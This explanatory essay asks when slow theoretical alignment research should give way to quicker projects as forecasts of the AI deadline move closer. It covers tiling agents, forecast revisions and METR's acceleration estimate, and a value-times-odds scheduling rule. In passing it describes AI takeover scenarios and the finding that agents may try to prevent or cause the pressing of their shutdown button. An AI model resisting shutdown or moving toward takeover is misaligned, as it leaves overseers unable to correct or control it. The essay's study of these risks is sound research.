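# When to abandon slow theoretical alignment research as the deadline moves closer

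## What is being decided, and what counts as the deadline?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. Developers cannot give a system this goal directly, so they train it on a proxy they can measure. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between that proxy and the true objective. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a company that wants a content recommender to benefit its users, but leaves "benefit" undefined and scores the system by the time users spend on the platform. Posts that leave people angry or addicted then score well because they hold attention. People can still notice a bad recommender and fix it, but this may stop being true for systems far more capable than their makers. Much alignment research is an attempt to have answers before that happens.

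Most alignment research studies existing models. Some of it is theoretical, and needs many years and several steps that each depend on the last before it yields anything usable. A slow line of research like this helps only if people finish it and apply it in time. In late 2026, several prominent forecasters cut their estimates of the time left, so researchers on slow lines and their funders have to decide whether to continue.

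### What slow theoretical work looks like

The standard example of slow theoretical alignment research is agent foundations. This is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, reasoning and agency are, meant to support the alignment of very capable AI. Alex Altair, who does this work, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his days reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He runs no experiments, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and, in his view, today's models do not show the phenomenon he is interested in. He adds that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

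One problem that takes years to study is whether an AI system will keep the safety properties its designers gave it, such as accepting correction, when it rewrites itself or builds a more capable successor. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it would choose to preserve it through such changes, the way a pattern repeats across a floor. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski asks the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another, which covers both an AI trusting its successor and people trusting an AI.

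A successor is worth building only if it can do things the first system can't, so the first system cannot predict and check every move the successor will make. The first system instead needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the field's open problems, compares this to planning a driving route before visiting a new city, when you trust your later self with the individual steps.

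Suppose both systems reason by proof from the same axioms, and the first tries to prove, for every statement φ, that if the successor proves φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, implies that if a standard system of arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", it can already prove φ. A system that trusts its own kind of proof for every statement can therefore prove anything, including false statements, which makes its proofs worthless. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Trusting without a reason doesn't work either. As Demski and Garrabrant note, agents who do that will put tasks off forever, because they can always do them later.

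Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post on the problem in June 2013, according to the reference page *Tiling Agents*. Twelve years later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic theorems for agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem does not apply. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which picks the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. Under the first theorem, an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks.

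The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. Their next theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, which is closer to real delegation. To prove it, they assume that the agent never gets stuck in a poor plan whose parts each look best, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". A follow-up paper gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes that paper as an incremental improvement.

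Engineers cannot yet act on any of this, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. *Seeking Collaborators* describes the stages that remain. The theory must first handle agents that cannot run every computation to the end, then people who do not fully know their own values, groups of people whose values conflict, people and machines that do not share the same concepts, and finally many powerful AIs that need to cooperate. The later stages use tools from the earlier ones, so the work is serial, meaning that people must do the steps one after another and extra staff cannot speed them up much.

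It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the problem and how much from neglect. In late 2024 Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so, and he thought this was partly because people expected to have too little time. So the delay since 2013 is weaker evidence that the problem is difficult than it looks. In the discussion of *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, one of the optimists named 2030 as a "semi-arbitrary deadline" for a robust solution to alignment through agent foundations.

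### Which event is the deadline?

For a research line, the deadline is the date after which a result can no longer affect how advanced AI turns out. People who talk about AI "timelines" often mean some other date. Many mean the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which serves badly as a deadline: in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, was answering claims that it had already arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates six things that "time until" can refer to:

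1. An AI system with particular capabilities exists.
2. AI has some particular impact in the physical world.
3. The point of no return passes, and human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.
4. AI has taken over AI research and development, with humans out of the loop.
5. AIs have visibly taken over.
6. Everyone is dead.

Only the point of no return is a deadline by definition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that it could come years before anything that looks like a takeover, and gave three ways this might happen. A company might hold a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, and have too little time to persuade rivals of the danger before they build their own. Weaker AIs might become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning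 so badly that no government takes the risk seriously, even though AI is not yet very capable at anything else. In each case, a theorem proved afterwards comes too late, although humans still appear to be in charge. Kokotajlo concluded that a near deadline most hurts career plans that take a long time to produce results, and that the deadline is nearer than the date of a visible takeover suggests.

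The takeover of AI research by AI is a harder case. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would prefer it alone to the best human researchers working without AI. If a theory of trust is meant to shape how developers build the first such system, the deadline falls before that system exists. If it is meant for that system's successors, the deadline may be later, as long as someone who still directs the research adopts the theory. If such systems could finish the theory themselves, their arrival might help this line of research instead of ending it, but that possibility needs a separate argument.

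The time left depends heavily on which event counts as the deadline. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far under one half, and he calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the full point of no return that year. By his estimates, a team has close to an even chance of running out of time by the end of 2027 if its deadline is the first event, and a lower chance if it is the second. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported a similar spread in an earlier forecast from the people behind the "AI 2027" scenario, who expected autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence nearer 2034. They have since moved their dates much earlier.

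One can object that no such point exists. *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* discusses a "soft" version, at which people could still switch the systems off but lack the political will, and someone replies there that political will comes and goes. If it can return, the loss was not irreversible. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. This is a fair objection to the word "point", but it matters less for the decision. If influence fades gradually, a late result loses its value gradually, and a single date simplifies that.

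Whatever the event, developers also have to apply a result to real AI systems. The time this takes is the application lag (L). If developers would need two years to apply a theorem, the team has to prove it at least two years before the deadline.

### What nobody knows, and what a team can do

A team deciding whether to abandon a slow line of research does not know when the deadline falls, and picking one year to plan for doesn't solve this. Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 deadline allows, and equally bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it doesn't. Governments or AI companies could also delay the deadline by agreeing to slow development.

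The team does not know how long the research will take either, but the history of another problem in the same field gives some idea. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out criteria for an AI that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved theorems that show why this is hard. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) judged that existing proposals met the 2015 criteria only partially. He offered a design, with proofs, that has five separate objectives ranked in strict priority, with deference to humans first and the assigned task last. Researchers took ten years to get from the question to a framework with guarantees, and developers would still have to train a system to learn the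 five objectives accurately.

Another question is whether the work would be useful once finished. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for a catastrophic version of the problem needs substantial further assumptions and evidence, and that the technical solutions so far greatly reduce model performance. If he is right, developers could have correct theorems and still have good reason not to use them.

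Agent foundations faces more basic doubts. A commenter on Altair's essay points out that the vast majority of pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. He or she also asks why anyone should rely on a theory of agency for future AI if researchers cannot test it on present AI or on humans. Another commenter cites Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments, all of which came from thinking first. The sceptic replies that experiments then sorted the good ideas from the bad. The prospects for agent foundations depend largely on whether agency is like computation, which turned out to have a clean formal definition, or like the many intuitive notions that never got one. No one can settle that today, so a team has to act on its estimate of how likely its line of research is to be sound.

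A team has five options for a slow line of research. It can **continue** as before. It can **narrow** the line to the part that might be useful sooner. Demski does some of this. His page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a side project that tries to guess what advice the finished theory would give, to get ideas for near-term machine learning research (MATS's *Abram Demski*). The team can **suspend** the line, keeping the notes and skills that a restart would need. It can **hand over** the work in a state that other people or later AI systems can pick up. Vladimir Nesov defends this option in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). Or it can **drop** the line and keep nothing in reserve.

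The main drawback of continuing a slow line of research is its opportunity cost, the other work the same people could be doing. Here, that work is a quick project that would yield a usable result within about a year. A slow line can be promising and still be the wrong thing to work on if the quick project is worth more. The comparison should account for people's skills, since a logician who would make a poor machine learning engineer gives up less by staying with logic.

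The comparison should count only the work that remains, not the effort already spent. Suppose two teams have each spent eight years on a five-step line of research, and one has finished four steps while the other has finished none. Both have spent the same unrecoverable effort, but the first has one step left and the second has five. Past progress should still inform the estimate of the remaining work, since eight years without a finished step suggests that the steps are longer than the team believed or that the line is unsound. But a team that continues so as not to have wasted the eight years is making a mistake.

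### Putting a number on the deadline

The deadline hazard (δ) is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. In the simplest model δ is constant, so the average wait is 1/δ years. An average wait of 15 years means a hazard of 1/15, or about 7% a year, and a wait of 3 years means 1/3, or about 33% a year.

If the deadline can fall at any moment, with a constant hazard of δ per year, the chance that it is still ahead after t years is e^(−δt). After five years, that chance is 72% with a hazard of 1/15 and 19% with a hazard of 1/3. A hazard of 1/3 gives an average wait of three years, but in this model the deadline has a 63% chance of arriving sooner than that. The constant hazard is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic short and makes the effect of a nearer deadline easy to see. Most people who expect powerful AI soon expect the risk per year to rise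 as systems improve.

Suppose a team is pursuing a slow line of research with five serial steps that average two years each, so the whole line averages ten years. Any one step might take six months or five years, and the line yields nothing usable until the fifth is done. The five stages that remain in the theory of tiling are a fair example, although the two-year figure is only an assumption for the arithmetic, and Demski gives no such estimate. Each step has a success rate (λ), the chance per year of completing it, of 1/2. The team cannot do two projects at once, but it could instead do a quick one that averages one year, with a success rate of 1, perhaps a better test of whether current models resist being switched off.

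## How far have estimates of the deadline moved?

Nobody can observe the deadline hazard, so a team has to estimate it from forecasts. These have moved a lot. The AI Futures Project is the easiest group to follow because it publishes forecasts every few months and explains the changes. It has changed its milestones almost as often as its dates, so each date below comes with the event it refers to.

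### One group's forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians for AGI as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the group's newer medians, which made the forecasts seem to have moved more than they had.

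In December 2025 the group released a new model that, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old one did. With Lifland's settings, the date moved from January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed growth curve, to December 2031. Very little of this shift came from new observations of AI progress. In the five-year version of the comparison, slower than expected progress on a coding measure accounted for only 0.6 of a year, while about two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. The old model had also not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug.

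Estimates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone called the "automated coder". Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

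In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because three ways of extrapolating had given him similar answers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

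| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

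The November change was bigger than it looks in the last two rows. The group expects a superhuman AI researcher to come after the automated coder, because it has to choose good research directions as well as write code. Lifland had expected the automated coder in January 2030. Three months after making that forecast, he expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### The measurement behind the November change

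The biggest reason was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

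That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

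If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, then AI alone lifts the pace to about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had implied a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, the December 2025 model from Lifland and colleagues was wrong about how AI affects AI research before coding is fully automatic, the part of the model that had added the most delay.

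Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra's estimate rises to around 10 times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic staff had reported about 12 times in informal polls.

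Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. Those runs gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date deserves the least trust because it comes from runs that Lifland and colleagues had thought very unlikely, and they have not yet settled why the model was wrong.

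### Did the November update go too far?

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but had grown less comfortable with them by the time he wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). His best objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli uses, experimental compute at twice its trend would raise overall progress to 1.24 times its old pace with no extra help from AI.

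He also doubts the staff polls. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because the OpenAI researchers work at a different company and were comparing new AI with older AI, but it still makes a speed-up of 12 times hard to believe.

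In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questions the task-length measure that the group relied on in April. Benchmark extrapolations give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google found, for the same models at an 80% success rate. Naam has little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his argument weakens the April revision more than the November one.

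These objections mostly reduce how far a forecast should move, but they do not show that it should have stayed the same or moved later. Public data already supported an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, though it attributed this to reasoning models rather than to AI doing the research. Even Mowshowitz, who worries that some people are overreacting, would be surprised if there were nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

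What happens after AI research is automated is less certain. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderately more confident that this will set off a runaway acceleration. Shortages of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Tadepalli adds that METR's evidence covers only AI research, while progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. A team whose deadline is the point of no return may therefore have longer than the 2027 dates suggest.

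### Longer forecasts, and how past ones did

Some forecasts are decades away from these dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median for AGI was 2047 if it meant unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task, and 2116 under another definition. The answers also changed a great deal with the form of the question, for example whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

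The academics answered about three years before METR's report came out, and one difficult task is enough to delay a milestone that covers all tasks. But the AI Futures Project's definition of AGI is also very broad, so definitions probably explain only part of the roughly twenty-year gap.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen. This is a good reason to discount cautious forecasts of the next two years of progress. It is weaker evidence against distant dates such as 2047, since a person can be wrong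 about benchmarks and right that the last few tasks will take a long time.

Some forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Forecasters in a wider survey also overestimated the end-of-year score on that benchmark, but they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of the overshoot.

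### Why past shortening is no reason to subtract more

The group's forecasts moved earlier in 2026, but subtracting another year from the latest one could be a mistake, because similar trends have reversed before. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then rose to 2028 and later to 2030. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 by November.

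By the rules of probability, a forecaster's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more worried next month already has grounds to be more worried today.

The rule allows a large but unlikely move in one direction to be balanced by a small but very likely move in the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the deadline falling in 2027, and a 4% chance to METR finding a very large acceleration. If the forecaster would go up to 68% after such a finding, they should go down to 18% without it, because 0.04 × 68 + 0.96 × 18 = 20. So a big jump after a surprising report doesn't by itself indicate panic. Tadepalli calls people's updates suspiciously asymmetric, and the way to check is to ask whether they would have moved their dates later,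 even slightly, after an unsurprising report.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he would revisit his forecast within a few months and expected to move it earlier. A perfectly coherent forecaster who expected to make that change would have made it immediately. Real people need time to work through what they know, so a reader who sees a remark like his can reasonably shift the published date a little earlier. Past revisions in one direction are not enough on their own to justify such a shift.

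A run of errors in one direction suggests a fault in the forecaster's method. The forecaster may be leaving out a cause of progress or reacting to news too slowly. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who changed their minds in November had reacted too slowly, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The remedy is to find the fault and correct for it once. As far as the forecaster can tell, the next estimate should then be as likely to be too early as too late. Ten errors may also share one cause, which would make them much weaker evidence than ten independent errors.

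Lifland's experience shows how uncertain such corrections are. His first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. He distrusted it and said 2030, which later seemed wiser to him. So he added time to the new model's output in December 2025 and added a smaller amount in August 2026, as he explains in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The next big surprise pointed toward an earlier date. He had learned that his models miss things, which is a better argument for a wider range than for a later date.

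The rule covers probabilities and averages, but a median can drift predictably. Someone who gives a 51% chance to 2028 and 49% to 2040 has a median of 2028, and learning the answer can only leave that median where it is or move it later. Tracking the chance of a deadline before some fixed year is therefore safer than tracking the median.

### From a median to a hazard

Most forecasts are given as medians, but the models of research value use a hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate δ, the chance that the deadline is still ahead after t years is e^(−δt). That chance falls to one half at the median wait of m years, so δ = ln 2 / m, or about 0.69 / m. A median of 2 years gives a rate of 0.35 a year. Because this rate applies continuously, the chance of the deadline arriving within the first year is lower, at 29%.

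| Median wait | Hazard (δ) per year | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 50% | 97% |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 29% | 82% |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 7% | 29% |
| 20 years | 0.035 | 3% | 16% |

The hazards of 1/15 and 1/3 used earlier correspond to medians of about ten and two years. Mowshowitz's remarks imply a median of one to two years for a superhuman AI researcher, and the AI academics' estimate of 2047 is about twenty years away.

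The conversion assumes that the median is a date for the point of no return. Most published forecasts are for capabilities instead, though in November 2020 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a team that expects governments or companies to slow it down would need a lower hazard.

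The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which would put the 90th percentile 3.3 times as far away as the median. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave both figures for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, about three times as far away as his median, so a constant risk fits his forecast well. Lifland's was October 2070, thirteen times as far away as his median. With the same median, a constant risk would have put it around 2038.

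Long tails like Lifland's arise when someone is unsure whom to believe. A team that gives equal weight to a median of 2 years and a median of 20 has a combined median of a little over 5 years and a hazard that starts at 0.19. If five years then pass without the deadline arriving, the short forecast has lost most of its weight and the hazard has dropped to about 0.09. At the start, the combined forecast gives a 10% chance that the deadline is more than 46 years away. A constant hazard calculated from the combined median would put that 10% point at 17 years. The difference matters most for research that takes a long time to produce results.

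## How does a nearer deadline change the value of slow research?

Once a team has chosen a deadline hazard, it can calculate its finishing chance (φ), the probability that it completes the work before the deadline. This assumes for now that the line of research is sound, so that enough work would eventually finish it. A nearer deadline lowers the finishing chance of every project, but much more for a long chain of steps than for a short one. Whether this should change what a team does first depends mostly on how many steps are left, and with only one left it may change nothing.

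### The chance of finishing in time

Take a line with one step to go. In any short stretch of time, the team's chance of completing the step is proportional to the success rate λ, and the chance that the deadline arrives is proportional to δ. The step comes first with a probability equal to its share of the combined rate:

φ = λ / (λ + δ)

A longer derivation gives the same answer. The team completes the step at time t with probability density λe^(−λt), and the probability that the deadline hasn't arrived by then is e^(−δt). Integrating the product over all t gives λ/(λ + δ), the probability that the team completes the step before the deadline.

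Because the hazard is constant, a team that has just finished its first step faces the same average wait for the deadline as it did at the start. The chances for each step therefore multiply, so the chance of finishing k equal steps before the deadline is (λ/(λ + δ))^k.

In the running example, each of the slow line's five steps takes two years on average (λ = 1/2), and the quick project takes one year on average (λ = 1).

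| Project | Mean wait of 15 years | Mean wait of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| One two-year step | 88% | 60% |
| Five two-year steps | 53% | 8% |
| Quick project | 94% | 75% |

Moving the deadline from 15 years to 3 cuts the quick project's chance by a fifth and the slow line's by 85%.

If applying the result takes L years after the last step, the deadline must also not arrive during those years. The probability of this is e^(−δL), where 1/δ is the mean wait for the deadline. A two-year lag multiplies the chance of finishing in time by 0.88 when the mean wait is 15 years and by 0.51 when it is 3 years. The chance that the five-step result is in use before the deadline is then 47% in the first case and 4% in the second.

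Without a lag, only the ratio of λ to δ matters, so doubling the speed of every step helps as much as doubling the mean wait for the deadline. If the mean wait is 3 years, either change raises the slow line's chance from 8% to 24%.

The number of steps matters even when the total length stays the same. Here are three lines of research that each take ten years on average:

| Structure | Mean wait of 15 years | Mean wait of 3 years |
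|---|---|---|
| One step averaging ten years | 60% | 23% |
| Five steps averaging two years each | 53% | 8% |
| A fixed schedule of exactly ten years | 51% | 4% |

Two researchers may both estimate that their work will take about ten years, but the one who thinks a single insight could settle the problem has more reason to hope for an early finish than the one whose plan has five steps, because finishing five steps early would take several lucky ideas instead of one.

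Uncertainty about the deadline hurts a team that expects plenty of time, because the deadline might come early, and helps a team that expects too little, because it might come late. If the team knew that the deadline was exactly 15 years away, the five-step line would have an 87% chance of finishing in time, compared with 53% for a random deadline with the same average. If the deadline were exactly 3 years away, the chance would be 2% instead of 8%. The 8% of cases where the line finishes before a random deadline with a three-year average typically require both fast work, which takes six years on average instead of ten, and a late deadline, which arrives after nine years on average instead of three.

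### Which project should come first

These percentages aren't enough to decide what to do. A team that starts with the quick project can still return to the slow research afterwards, so the choice is often which to do first.

Suppose the team plans to do both projects, one after the other. The chance of finishing both is the product of the two finishing chances, so it is the same in either order. With a mean wait of 15 years until the deadline, it is 94% × 53%, or 50%. The order matters only when the deadline leaves time for just one project. Putting the slow project first raises its chance of being finished from 50% to 53%, a gain of 3.3 percentage points, but lowers the quick project's chance from 94% to 50%, a loss of 43.6 points. So the slow project has to be worth about 13 times as much as the quick one to go first.

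In general, let the slow line be worth S if the team finishes it in time and the quick project Q, with finishing chances φₛ and φ_q. The expected values of the two orders are:

- slow line first: φₛS + φₛφ_qQ
- quick project first: φ_qQ + φₛφ_qS

Subtracting the shared terms, the slow line should go first when Sφₛ(1 − φ_q) is larger than Qφ_q(1 − φₛ). Dividing both sides by (1 − φₛ)(1 − φ_q) gives

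S × φₛ/(1 − φₛ) > Q × φ_q/(1 − φ_q)

The fraction φ/(1 − φ) is the odds of finishing, so the team should start with the project that has the larger value × odds. The rule extends to any number of projects, because any order that breaks it has two adjacent projects that the team would do better to swap.

The same rule gives the best order for answering questions in a quiz. *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (Bertsekas and Castanon, 1998) describes a quiz in which a contestant chooses the order of the questions, earns a reward for each right answer, and must stop at the first wrong one but keeps the rewards already earned. The contestant should rank the questions by reward × odds, which accounts for losing the chance to earn the remaining rewards after a wrong answer. Ranking by reward × probability ignores that loss. A deadline stops a research team as a wrong answer stops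 the contestant, and it is more likely to arrive during a long project.

With a mean wait of 15 years, the odds of finishing before the deadline are 15 to 1 for the quick project and about 1.15 to 1 for the slow line, so the slow line has to be worth 13 times as much. With a mean wait of 3 years, the odds are 3 to 1 and 0.084 to 1, and the factor rises to 36. If the deadline were very distant, the factor would be 10, because the slow line takes ten times as long.

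A team that values the slow research at 20 times the quick project should start with the slow research if the mean wait until the deadline is 15 years, and with the quick project if it is 3 years. The better starting choice changes at a mean wait of about 5.7 years. If the team values the slow research at 50 times the quick project, it should start with the slow research in both cases. At 5 times, it should start with the quick project in both.

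Nobody can measure these values well, which limits how useful a deadline forecast is for making the choice. Shortening the mean wait from 15 years to 3 multiplies the required value by 2.7. Two researchers could easily disagree by more than that about how much a theory of trust between AI systems is worth compared with a better test of whether models resist being switched off. If they argue only about timelines, they may overlook a larger disagreement about the value of the research.

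The rule changes if the team will only do one project, perhaps because its grant covers only one or because its members will then go their separate ways. Bertsekas and Castanon point out that a contestant who may answer only one question should choose the one with the highest reward × probability. By that measure, the slow line has to be worth 1.8 times the quick project with 15 years left and 9.6 times with 3 years left. The required ratio is lower than for a team that can do more than one project, because this team can't save the slow line for later, and it rises more steeply as the deadline approaches.

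More often, one quick project leads to another. If there is an endless supply of equally good ones, a team that does nothing else would expect to finish 15 before the deadline when the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years, and 3 when it is 3 years. These numbers equal the odds of finishing a single quick project, so the factors of 13 and 36 hold for an endless supply too.

### The link to the Gittins index

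Value × odds is a version of the Gittins index, which scores uncertain options one at a time so that they can be ranked without comparing every possible plan. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarize the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a research line, the certain option could be a steady flow of small results that lasts until the deadline. The index is the yearly flow at which the team would be indifferent between taking it now and working on the line first, and it equals δ × value × odds. If the slow line is worth 100 units, its index is 7.7 units a year when the mean wait for the deadline is 15 years and 2.8 when it is 3. A quick project worth 10 units has an index of 10 in both cases.

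Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, derives the ordering by swapping two neighbouring jobs, much as above, but his jobs have fixed lengths and he discounts later rewards at a constant rate. He shows that this discounting is equivalent to a constant chance that everything ends after each move, which is how the deadline works here. One of his examples is a researcher dividing time among favourite open problems. The lecture notes in NPTEL's *Application of stochastic processes in areas like scheduling* give a discounted ordering rule for jobs of random length.

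A team can also use the index to decide whether to switch projects halfway. Each finished step raises the slow project's index, because fewer steps remain for the same payoff. So if the team was right to start, it has no reason to switch to an equally good quick project, unless it has changed its mind about the deadline, the values or the speed of the work.

The theorem behind the index needs strong assumptions. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* gives two of them: discounting at a constant rate, and options that are independent, so that working on one reveals nothing about another. The theorem also assumes that a project stays the same while the team is away from it. This often fails in research, because people forget things and change jobs, and someone else may solve the problem in the meantime. Scully and Terenin call the exact theorem "rather fragile", but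 they also show that policies based on the index often do well where the theorem doesn't hold. A team can reasonably use value × odds as a first estimate, but should distrust it when two projects score about the same.

### When the deadline cancels out

For a project with one step and no lag, the odds of finishing are λ/δ. To compare two such projects, we compare Sλₛ/δ with Qλ_q/δ, and δ cancels. The project with the larger product of value and success rate should therefore come first, whether the deadline is three years away or thirty.

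A two-year project should go before a one-year project only if it is worth at least twice as much. If the mean wait until the deadline is 15 years, putting the slow project first raises its chance of finishing in time by 5.5 percentage points and lowers the quick project's chance by 11. If the mean wait is 3 years, the changes are 15 and 30 points. A nearer deadline therefore makes the order matter more but doesn't change which order is better.

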